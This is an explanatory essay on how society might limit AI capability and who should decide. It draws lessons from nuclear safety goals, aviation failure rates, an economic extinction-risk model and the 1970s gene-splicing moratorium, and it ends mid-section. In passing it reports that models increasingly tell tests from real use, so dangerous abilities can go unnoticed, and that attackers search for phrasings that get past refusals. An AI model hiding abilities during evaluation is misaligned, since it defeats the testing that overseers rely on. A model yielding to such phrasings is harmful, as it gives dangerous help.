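# How Much AI Capability Society Should Accept, and Who Should Decide

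## What a limit on AI capability could mean

A limit on AI capability is a rule, an agreement or a company's own decision that restricts what AI can do, how fast it improves, or who may use it and for what. Governments and scientists have set comparable limits on nuclear power, gene splicing, embryo research and genetically modified crops. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, while the United States is still debating limits on AI. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) describes a US Congress under mounting pressure to act and divided over what to do.

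A legislator is likely to face this question when a company has a model with a new ability that is both useful and dangerous. Suppose the model finds security flaws in software. The people who maintain the software can use it to repair the flaws, but a criminal can use it to break in. The legislator could decide separately whether the company may build the model, whether its own engineers may use it at work, and whether the company may sell it, since allowing one of these does not require allowing the next.

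Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such a model by April 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could search important software for flaws. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that the model found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks.

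Mythos Preview was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone is allowed to use it that way. Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company that built it or by outside customers. Most product law starts at the point of sale, but AI companies also use their models internally to help build the next ones. Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI models to help build more capable ones, and a law that covered only sales would not restrict it.

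As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task, in human working hours, a model can complete about half the time. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least sixteen hours, close to the most METR could measure. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention, but Anthropic's chief executive,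 Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that they could soon be able to.

### Five things a rule can restrict

The most direct rule would restrict what a model is able to do. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers suggested limiting how intelligent a future system may become at the October 2026 meeting of The Curve, a yearly conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. A treaty against superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be one such limit. Newton points out that a lot depends on how one defines and assesses intelligence, and that nobody yet has the means to enforce such a cap. A capability ceiling is a level that no one may build beyond. It differs from a capability threshold, which triggers extra duties or safeguards once a model reaches it but lets the company continue after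 it has done the extra work.

A speed limit restricts how fast AI capability may grow without setting a maximum. Anthropic's version, announced on 30 November, is a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

Rules can also restrict inputs such as chips, electricity and data centres, as American export controls do for advanced chips. A regulator can also count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations). Operations are much easier to count than intelligence, but the link between the two is loosening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers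 apply after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A cap on the initial training run would miss those gains. Cheating is also a worry because, as Anthropic observes, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Who has access to a model is a separate question. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had access to Mythos Preview at the start of Glasswing, while the general public did not. Anthropic therefore answered the legislator's three questions by building the model, using it internally, and releasing it only to some customers. Restricting access did not make the model less capable, so the restriction works only if Anthropic keeps everyone else from getting the model.

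A rule can also forbid particular uses of a model without restricting the model itself or who can have it. The European Union's AI Act forbids employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same employer may use the same model to draft letters. Such a rule preserves most of the model's benefits, but the authorities have to find out what people do with the model, and the rule is unlikely to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

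### What it means to absorb a capability

Calls for a limit often rest on the claim that society needs time to keep up with AI. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. (Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) "Keeping up" with a capability, or "absorbing" it, is vague, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cycle in which people identify a risk, work out possible responses, put the suitable ones in place and measure whether they help. On this account, a society is resilient if it can keep repeating the cycle.

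For AI, the loop has to achieve at least three things. Defenders must repair weaknesses before attackers use them, institutions and workers must adjust to what machines now do, and someone must remain able to notice and correct mistakes.

The best numbers are on the repair of software flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in open-source software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in that ledger, 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Poireault (2026) reported the count in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

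Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against Anthropic's own and concluded that only part of the criticism holds. The ledger leaves out vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch, so 217 is a minimum, and the true number is probably well above it. Some findings also don't need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Still, 15 recorded fixes against 12,000 new findings is a bad sign for open-source projects, which have the fewest paid staff.

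How well software flaws get repaired depends heavily on who has to repair them. Over 100 Mozilla developers worked for roughly two months before the Firefox browser shipped 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. The free program-analysis toolkit radare2 has more than a million lines of code and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby and writes under the name pancake. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) writes that 372 well-written reports arrived in one email at one in the morning, with steps to reproduce each flaw and no false alarms that pancake could spot. The project's rules call for disclosing and fixing any known flaw within 24 hours.

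Patching every flaw would not help a worker whose job has changed or a ministry whose rules no longer fit. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. If a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, as Anthropic says, someone has to rethink training and unemployment insurance, while elections stay on their constitutional schedule.

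Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much calmer about this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, rather than to a new species. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, however fast AI research moves. Anthropic's own experience gives them some support, since slower human review soon held up the gains from faster coding there. But the flaw reports reached radare2 two weeks after its maintainer signed up. Slow economic change would give workers time to adapt, but it would not give a maintainer with 372 open flaws more time to fix them.

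People may disagree even about the goal of adjusting to AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may change it. For example, a school might cope with AI by going back to handwritten exams, or adapt by changing what it teaches. Someone who asks for time to absorb AI might mean either, and the two would probably take different amounts of time.

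The ability to correct mistakes can weaken even while everything else goes well. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but its workforce had plainly adjusted. Human review then became the bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. This is useful, but one AI system is now checking another's work. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for outside testers: models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment. Some decisions are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make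 up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies.

In the radare2 case, by contrast, Mythos did what its operators asked and its reports were good, but the maintainer was short of time. Giving defenders a head start helps with that kind of problem. It does almost nothing for an office worker who may need years to find a new trade, or for a reviewer who can no longer follow the code.

### Facts, values and acceptable risk

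Whether to wait, and how much danger to accept in the meantime, depends on how large the risk is and on how much risk is acceptable, to whom, and for what benefit. People tend to treat these two questions as one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard procedure, which separates them. Analysts estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Someone then compares the estimate with criteria for acceptable risk, ideally written down beforehand, and makes a decision. Aviation and nuclear regulators write such criteria as numerical probabilities. A deciding body's risk tolerance is the level of expected harm it is willing to accept.

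Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity. Take a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths, and compare it with the certainty of 10 deaths:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and 1 × 10 = 10.

An expert with good data can supply both lines, but expert training doesn't show whether a society should treat the two prospects as equals, or accept either one in exchange for a faster cancer treatment when the people who would die and the people who would recover are different people. A virologist's knowledge of viruses doesn't give their view on that more weight than a bus driver's. Bengio and colleagues respect this division. More than 100 experts contributed to their assessment, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the assessment makes no specific policy recommendations.

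Experts can settle the factual question, but they are far from doing so. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no real cause for concern in Anthropic's account of self-improvement, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl called it a "hype train" that the big companies were all boarding. Sceptics also note that Anthropic has products to sell. Lab leaders, by contrast, say that a catastrophe could come as soon as next year, according to Newton. The US government has alternated between something close to licensing and telling companies to speed up.

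Lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. More research reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to judge which mistake would be worse.

The estimate also depends on which rule is adopted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger varies with how developers train, test and restrain their models. That seems right, so a legislator should ask experts for a separate estimate for each rule under consideration. Amodei's conclusion, to slow down without stopping, also draws on value judgements, including that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the medical benefits are worth some remaining risk.

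Technical measures can contain hidden value judgements, and marginal risk is a clear example. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline, such as models already available. The idea is sensible because withholding one model protects nobody if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. European transport regulators use a similar principle, which requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. But AI companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving.

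How much total risk a limit on added risk allows depends on the starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model adds 10% to the risk that existed just before its release, and that a company accepts increases of up to 10%. Every model would pass, and after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1 to the tenth power). If the company instead measured each increase from the original level, only the first model would pass. Choosing the starting point is therefore a decision about how much risk people should bear, and at present each company makes it for itself.

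Capability thresholds use a model's ability as a stand-in for risk, and largely leave out how many attackers there are and how good the defences are. The same model for finding software flaws is more dangerous to radare2 than to Firefox. Harms such as discrimination may not show up in a capability test, so some researchers want panels that include the public to help set the criteria.

### Four questions to ask of any limit

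Reactors, embryos and language models have little in common, but the same questions apply to a limit on any of them.

1. **What was limited?** Public argument often blurs this. A company that withholds a model from customers while its engineers use it every day has limited access, and the capability still exists.

2. **Who decided?** It may be a company, a profession, a regulator, a parliament or voters. Access to Mythos Preview was Anthropic's choice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, so the government was then deciding about access too.

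3. **On what evidence?** The department cited national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Outsiders can hardly check a reason of that sort. They can check a published test result, or a count of unrepaired flaws, and argue about it, as Cornelißen did with VulnCheck.

4. **Could the limit be revised?** Knowledge of the risk changes, and so do the defences. Anthropic says it may lengthen its 14-day wait over time. Since the wait is voluntary, it could also shorten it. A statute is harder to loosen under commercial pressure, and for the same reason harder to correct if it turns out to restrict the wrong thing.

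## How nuclear regulators put acceptable risk in numbers

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, published figures for how much a nuclear power plant may add to its neighbours' risk of death. American regulators had approved reactors for three decades without such figures. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to define it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that the agency's predecessor wrote to Congress in 1956 about reducing the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum". Nobody could calculate that probability at the time, so engineers assumed that a bad accident would happen and designed barriers to contain it, without estimating how much risk remained.

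### Measuring what people accept

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a way to find the acceptable level of risk. Starr reasoned that people already trade safety for benefits when they drive, fly or go down a mine, so accident statistics should show what trade they are willing to make. Economists call this method revealed preferences. Starr plotted the risk of death from various activities against their benefit in dollars, and separated the activities people choose from those they can hardly avoid, such as living with electric power.

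Three patterns seemed to emerge. People accepted roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. The risk they accepted rose with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit made eight times the risk acceptable. They also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. Starr applied the approach to nuclear power by using the deaths from conventional electricity, about four a year for each million-kilowatt power station, as the standard for a reactor.

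Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and found that his curves did not hold. In their fit, accepted risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, so doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the voluntary risk but 64 times the involuntary risk. The refitted curves also crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to plot. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another reasonable method gave $100. Starr had attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen mainly blamed later writers for treating them as laws.

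Better data would not have solved the whole problem, because accident records show only what risks people put up with, and people may have had poor information or no alternative. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge how risky and how beneficial 30 activities and technologies were, and what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people took them voluntarily and how familiar they were.

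The participants saw little relation between the existing risks and benefits of activities, and they thought most of the risks were too high. If society had already struck the balance that Starr looked for, the more beneficial activities should have been the riskier ones, and people should have been fairly content with the risks. The levels of risk that participants called acceptable, unlike the existing levels, did rise with the benefit. The nine characteristics reduced to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, which helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. In related work, nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. People saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, and experts rated these characteristics much as the public did.

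Seventy-six members of one civic group can't represent a country, but a replication almost forty years later, with a more diverse group of Americans, found nearly the same ranking of risks and an even stronger influence of dread. A regulator that counts only deaths will therefore set limits that many people reject. An engineer might fairly object that spending on road safety would save more lives than spending the same money on a dreaded but tiny risk. But people's dread also depends on things that a death rate doesn't measure, such as whether the people at risk had any say and whether a whole town could die at once.

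### From 0.1% to a yearly probability

By the time of the survey, engineers could estimate the chance of a reactor accident using probabilistic risk assessment, which a 1975 government study had introduced to the field. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiply the probabilities. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that sequence would destroy the reactor once in 100,000 years. The analysts then add up the probabilities of all the sequences they can think of.

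The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979, prompted the push to compare such estimates with a public standard. Less than two months later, the NRC's expert advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals. A presidential commission also told the agency to explain its safety philosophy. The committee produced a trial set of goals in 1980, tentatively proposing that plant owners spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early death. After two public workshops, a draft and a two-year trial, the Commission issued its final policy in August 1986.

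The policy's principle is that a plant's neighbours should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". Two numerical objectives define what counts as significant. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

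To turn these percentages into probabilities, one needs the background death rates. Taking an American's yearly risk as about 1 in 2,000 for a fatal accident and 1 in 500 for a fatal cancer gives:

0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death.

0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer death.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for advanced reactors uses exactly these values.

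The Commission chose 0.1% by judging how much risk a plant's neighbours should have to bear, after hearing from industry, public interest groups and universities. No calculation produced the figure. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk. The Commission explained that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

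Both objectives limit the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people are at risk, so they allow more deaths where more people live. The cancer objective allows an average of 0.02 deaths a year if 10,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, and two a year if a million do. The policy's other qualitative principle, which covers society as a whole, is that nuclear power should be comparable to or safer than competing ways of generating electricity, but it has no number attached. The advisory committee's earlier trial goals limited total deaths. They also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, through a risk-aversion factor of 1.2 that the final policy left out. Used as an exponent, this factor makes one accident with 1,000 deaths count about as much as 4,000 separate deaths.

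### One core in 10,000 reactor-years

A neighbour's risk of death is hard to calculate because it depends on the weather, the evacuation and the building around the reactor. Engineers wanted a target for the reactor itself, so the 1983 trial version included a target of less than one large-scale core melt per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Commission dropped this target from the final text in 1986 but revived it in 1990, when it told its staff that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year was a useful subsidiary benchmark.

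One in 10,000 sounds remote, but the United States has close to 100 power reactors. For 100 reactors that only just meet the benchmark:

100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 a year, or one damaged core per century on average.

Over 40 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33%.

A regulator who adopts this benchmark accepts a one-in-three chance of another damaged core somewhere in the fleet within 40 years. Most such accidents should not kill anyone outside the plant, because the containment building should hold. The NRC's staff added a second benchmark, that containment should fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. Together, the two benchmarks limit core damage with failed containment to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or about a 4% chance across the fleet over the same 40 years.

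One attempt to set a subsidiary target failed. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. The staff tried for years to write a definition and found that any version would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% objectives, so engineers would have been enforcing a much stricter policy than the one the Commission had adopted. The Commission let the staff stop trying in 1993.

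### British bands and the aviation figure

British regulators set an upper and a lower threshold for a person's annual risk of death. Under guidance that the Health and Safety Executive first published for nuclear power in 1988, a risk above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable whatever the benefit. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators normally ask for no further reduction. Between the thresholds, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means making every improvement whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit. An operator that exposes a member of the public to a risk of 1 in 50,000 must therefore still make any such improvements, even though the risk is well below the limit.

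Aviation uses a much smaller number and a different unit, failures per hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control as one failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate it by flying. Engineers meet the limit by combining parts. If three independent control channels each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if they share a design fault, all three may fail together close to once in 1,000 hours.

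Levy and Perl, relying on a 2011 paper, write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a fault in software certified under the industry's main standard. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show that this may mean little. The flight-control software followed its specification, which allowed it to push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

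### What the numbers changed, and what they missed

The American goals had more influence on the rules than on any single licence. In 1990 the Commission said that the plants it had sampled did better than the health objectives, but that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. In 2000 the NRC's staff said that the policy was not a regulation but had influenced decisions about safety upgrades at existing plants. If an upgrade would substantially reduce the chance of core damage, the staff then compare its benefits with its costs.

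Measuring risk also led plant owners to look for its sources. From 1988 the NRC asked each owner to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used a probabilistic assessment. Designers of new reactors began aiming for one damaged core in 100,000 reactor-years, a tenth of the benchmark rate. Estimated risks for new designs are now at least ten times lower than for the existing fleet. The targets probably contributed to this reduction, although companies also had large investments to protect.

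The estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first estimated that an accident was 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated and put it at twice as likely. Regulators can't quickly check such estimates against operating experience. If 100 reactors were ten times more dangerous than the benchmark allows, they would still have a 37% chance of running for ten years without core damage.

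The goals set after the Three Mile Island accident were also weak on human error, one of the accident's main causes. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The advisory committee wrote in 1987 that the methods of analysis mostly dealt with a plant's design, and in 1990 all the commissioners agreed that the quality of a plant's operation was vital but could not be quantified in the same way.

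Fukushima exposed another gap in the American objectives, which is that they count only deaths. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. Few if any people died from radiation, but more than 100,000 had to leave their homes, a harm the objectives would barely reflect. The NRC's staff had already pointed out this problem in 1997, citing the land contaminated by Chernobyl. After Fukushima they offered the Commission the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage, and most of the advisory committee supported it. In 2013 the Commission decided to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead, and it has never changed the 1986 policy statement.

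The dispute in the United States is about what a company must do once it is below a limit. For 50 years, American facilities have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses were already within the legal maximum. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to abolish this duty and keep the maximum doses. Facilities would instead have to take stricter measures as doses approached the maximum. President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear output, partly to supply AI data centres, and has ordered the NRC to reform. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and not lowering the standard. The change was still pending when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) was published in late August.

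The NRC says the maximum doses are well below the levels associated with health effects, and it expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep exposure down. But cancer risk rises with dose, so workers could face more risk under the same limit if companies stop trying to reduce doses further, which Britain's middle band is meant to prevent.

### Why the method is hard to use for AI

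Ziosi and colleagues describe several attempts to adapt nuclear and aviation methods to frontier AI. A regulator could set a numerical risk limit for AI, but finding out whether a model meets it would be harder.

In 1975 nuclear engineers had almost no meltdowns to count, but they could calculate the risk of one from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes. A language model has no such parts. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, none with a known failure rate. Analysts also need a list of the ways things can go wrong, and most organisations that work with AI do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse it.

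The alternative is to test the whole model. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. The trials must also resemble real use, and testing must start over for each new model. A reactor may run for 40 years on much the same design, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months.

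Attackers also adapt. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI. If a model gives dangerous help in response to only one phrasing in a million, users typing at random will rarely find it, but an attacker will search for it, use it every time and perhaps publish it. In one study that Levy and Perl cite, trivial changes in the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20% of cases. Such figures are even less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

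AI failures are likely to happen together, because copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. If each of a million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the world should expect about one a year. If one hidden flaw affects every copy, there is instead a one-in-a-million chance each year that all million fail at once. The expected number of failures is the same, but a society can recover much more easily from one failure a year than from a million at once. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Fukushima, where one wave disabled three reactors. Shared flaws also limit what a company gains by having one copy of a model check another's work, because the checker may have the same flaw.

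### A proposal for a public failure rate

Levy and Perl nonetheless think that regulators should set a numerical standard for high-risk AI systems. A public authority would first decide how often a system may fail and over what range of conditions it has to work. The developer would then have to show by statistical testing that the system meets the standard. They compare the authority's decision to setting a road speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society tolerates for the sake of mobility.

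One example is a car's automatic braking system, which uses a camera to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes images that the system classifies correctly and alters each one many times, for instance by simulating glare or a scratched lens. For each altered image, the tester records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rated most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often a wrong answer would score higher than the correct one. The tester then averages this rate over many images and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the public limit.

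This has three advantages. The value judgement is stated openly before testing starts, outsiders can repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and the developer must retake the test after every significant update. A regulator could probably use something like it for a camera with a narrow job, provided the limit is modest.

But the method can't support the aviation figure that Levy and Perl adopt for the braking system. They calculate the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that works for any distribution but is very cautious. To reduce that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a tester would need about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take more than 70 years at a billion images per second. The method also depends heavily on the bell curve, even though a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle, where there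 is practically no data to check the fit. In one check on text with typing errors, the method's estimate was 0.17 percentage points away from the true value. That error is very small for most purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

Language models fit the scheme badly in other ways. When their input contains typing errors, their scores often do not follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. The certificate does not cover attackers or situations outside the tested range. Failure is also harder to define for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and carries out tasks online than for a braking system, which either detects a pedestrian or doesn't. Levy and Perl acknowledge most of these limits. They also point out that no major jurisdiction has begun the public deliberation that their first step requires, and that AI has no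 accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate.

### Weighing extinction against growth

The economist Charles Jones approached the question from the side of the benefits, as Starr had done. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone, and works out how long a society should keep using it. In the simplest version, it should continue as long as

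g / δ > v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here g is the yearly growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. A person gets wellbeing u(c) from a year of life at consumption level c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. Together they give v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which Jones puts at about six for the United States today. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the left side, g/δ, is ten, which is more than six, so the society should start. The highest risk at which it should start at all is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7% a year.

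As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises. The society should stop when v(c) reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on the parameter gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table shows the results for the same growth and risk. Its last column applies the same wellbeing function to a one-off choice between staying at today's level of consumption and taking a gamble in which people either die or get unlimited consumption.

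| Gamma | Stop after | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction by then | Largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% | 7.7% |

The result depends mainly on gamma. When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, so great wealth can make up for a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. When gamma is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people in a rich country are already so close to it that even unlimited wealth would add little. Two economists who agree about the technology but choose different values of gamma could therefore disagree about whether to run it for two years or for forty.

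All of these figures are far higher than the NRC's 1 in 2 million a year. The safety goals compare a reactor with other dangers and with other ways of making electricity, whereas in Jones's model a large enough benefit can justify almost any danger. The model also needs a value for δ, and AI researchers disagree widely about it. A government could use the model to work out what risk would be too high under given assumptions, but not whether a particular AI system exceeds it.

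Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also prolongs life, because they are then weighing lives against lives, and gamma hardly matters. Suppose AI halved a yearly death rate of 1%. Expected remaining life would double from 100 years to 200, and someone who cared only about their own expected years would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%. The acceptable risk would be far lower for anyone who also cares about future generations, since extinction would prevent their lives too.

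## How scientists and a city council limited gene splicing in the 1970s

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting and joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides and may start making something new, such as human insulin.

American biologists developed gene splicing in the early 1970s, and some of them soon feared it. Unlike reactor engineers, they had no failure rates for estimating the risk, and nobody knew what an altered bacterium might do outside a laboratory. *E. coli*, the species they usually used, also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might therefore spread from a laboratory to people.

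In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz, called Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Berg put off the experiment, but by the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance.

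### A moratorium and a conference

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to observe a moratorium on just two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. To prepare for the moratorium's end, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to study the hazards and draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

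Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium dismayed many scientists but that everyone observed it. It had no inspectors, so the claim of full compliance rests largely on how few laboratories could do the work and how well their staff knew each other.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, joined by a few lawyers and officials, some company scientists and 16 journalists. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that few women attended and nobody came from China or the Global South. The public had no part in the discussion. Alex Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025) that scientists queued at the payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about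 the latest advances. The lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not write careful rules, less sympathetic outsiders would.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now heckled the others, saying that nobody could even measure the risks. Despite such objections, the participants agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions.

The participants at Asilomar did not discuss the ethics of altering human beings. Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the meeting, write that they deliberately left out ethical and legal questions because time was short and the applications were still speculative. Biological weapons were left out too because a recent treaty had apparently dealt with them, but the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. The participants did not discuss money either.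 Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on a key technique, and Berg was horrified when he learned of it a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

### Matching containment to hazard

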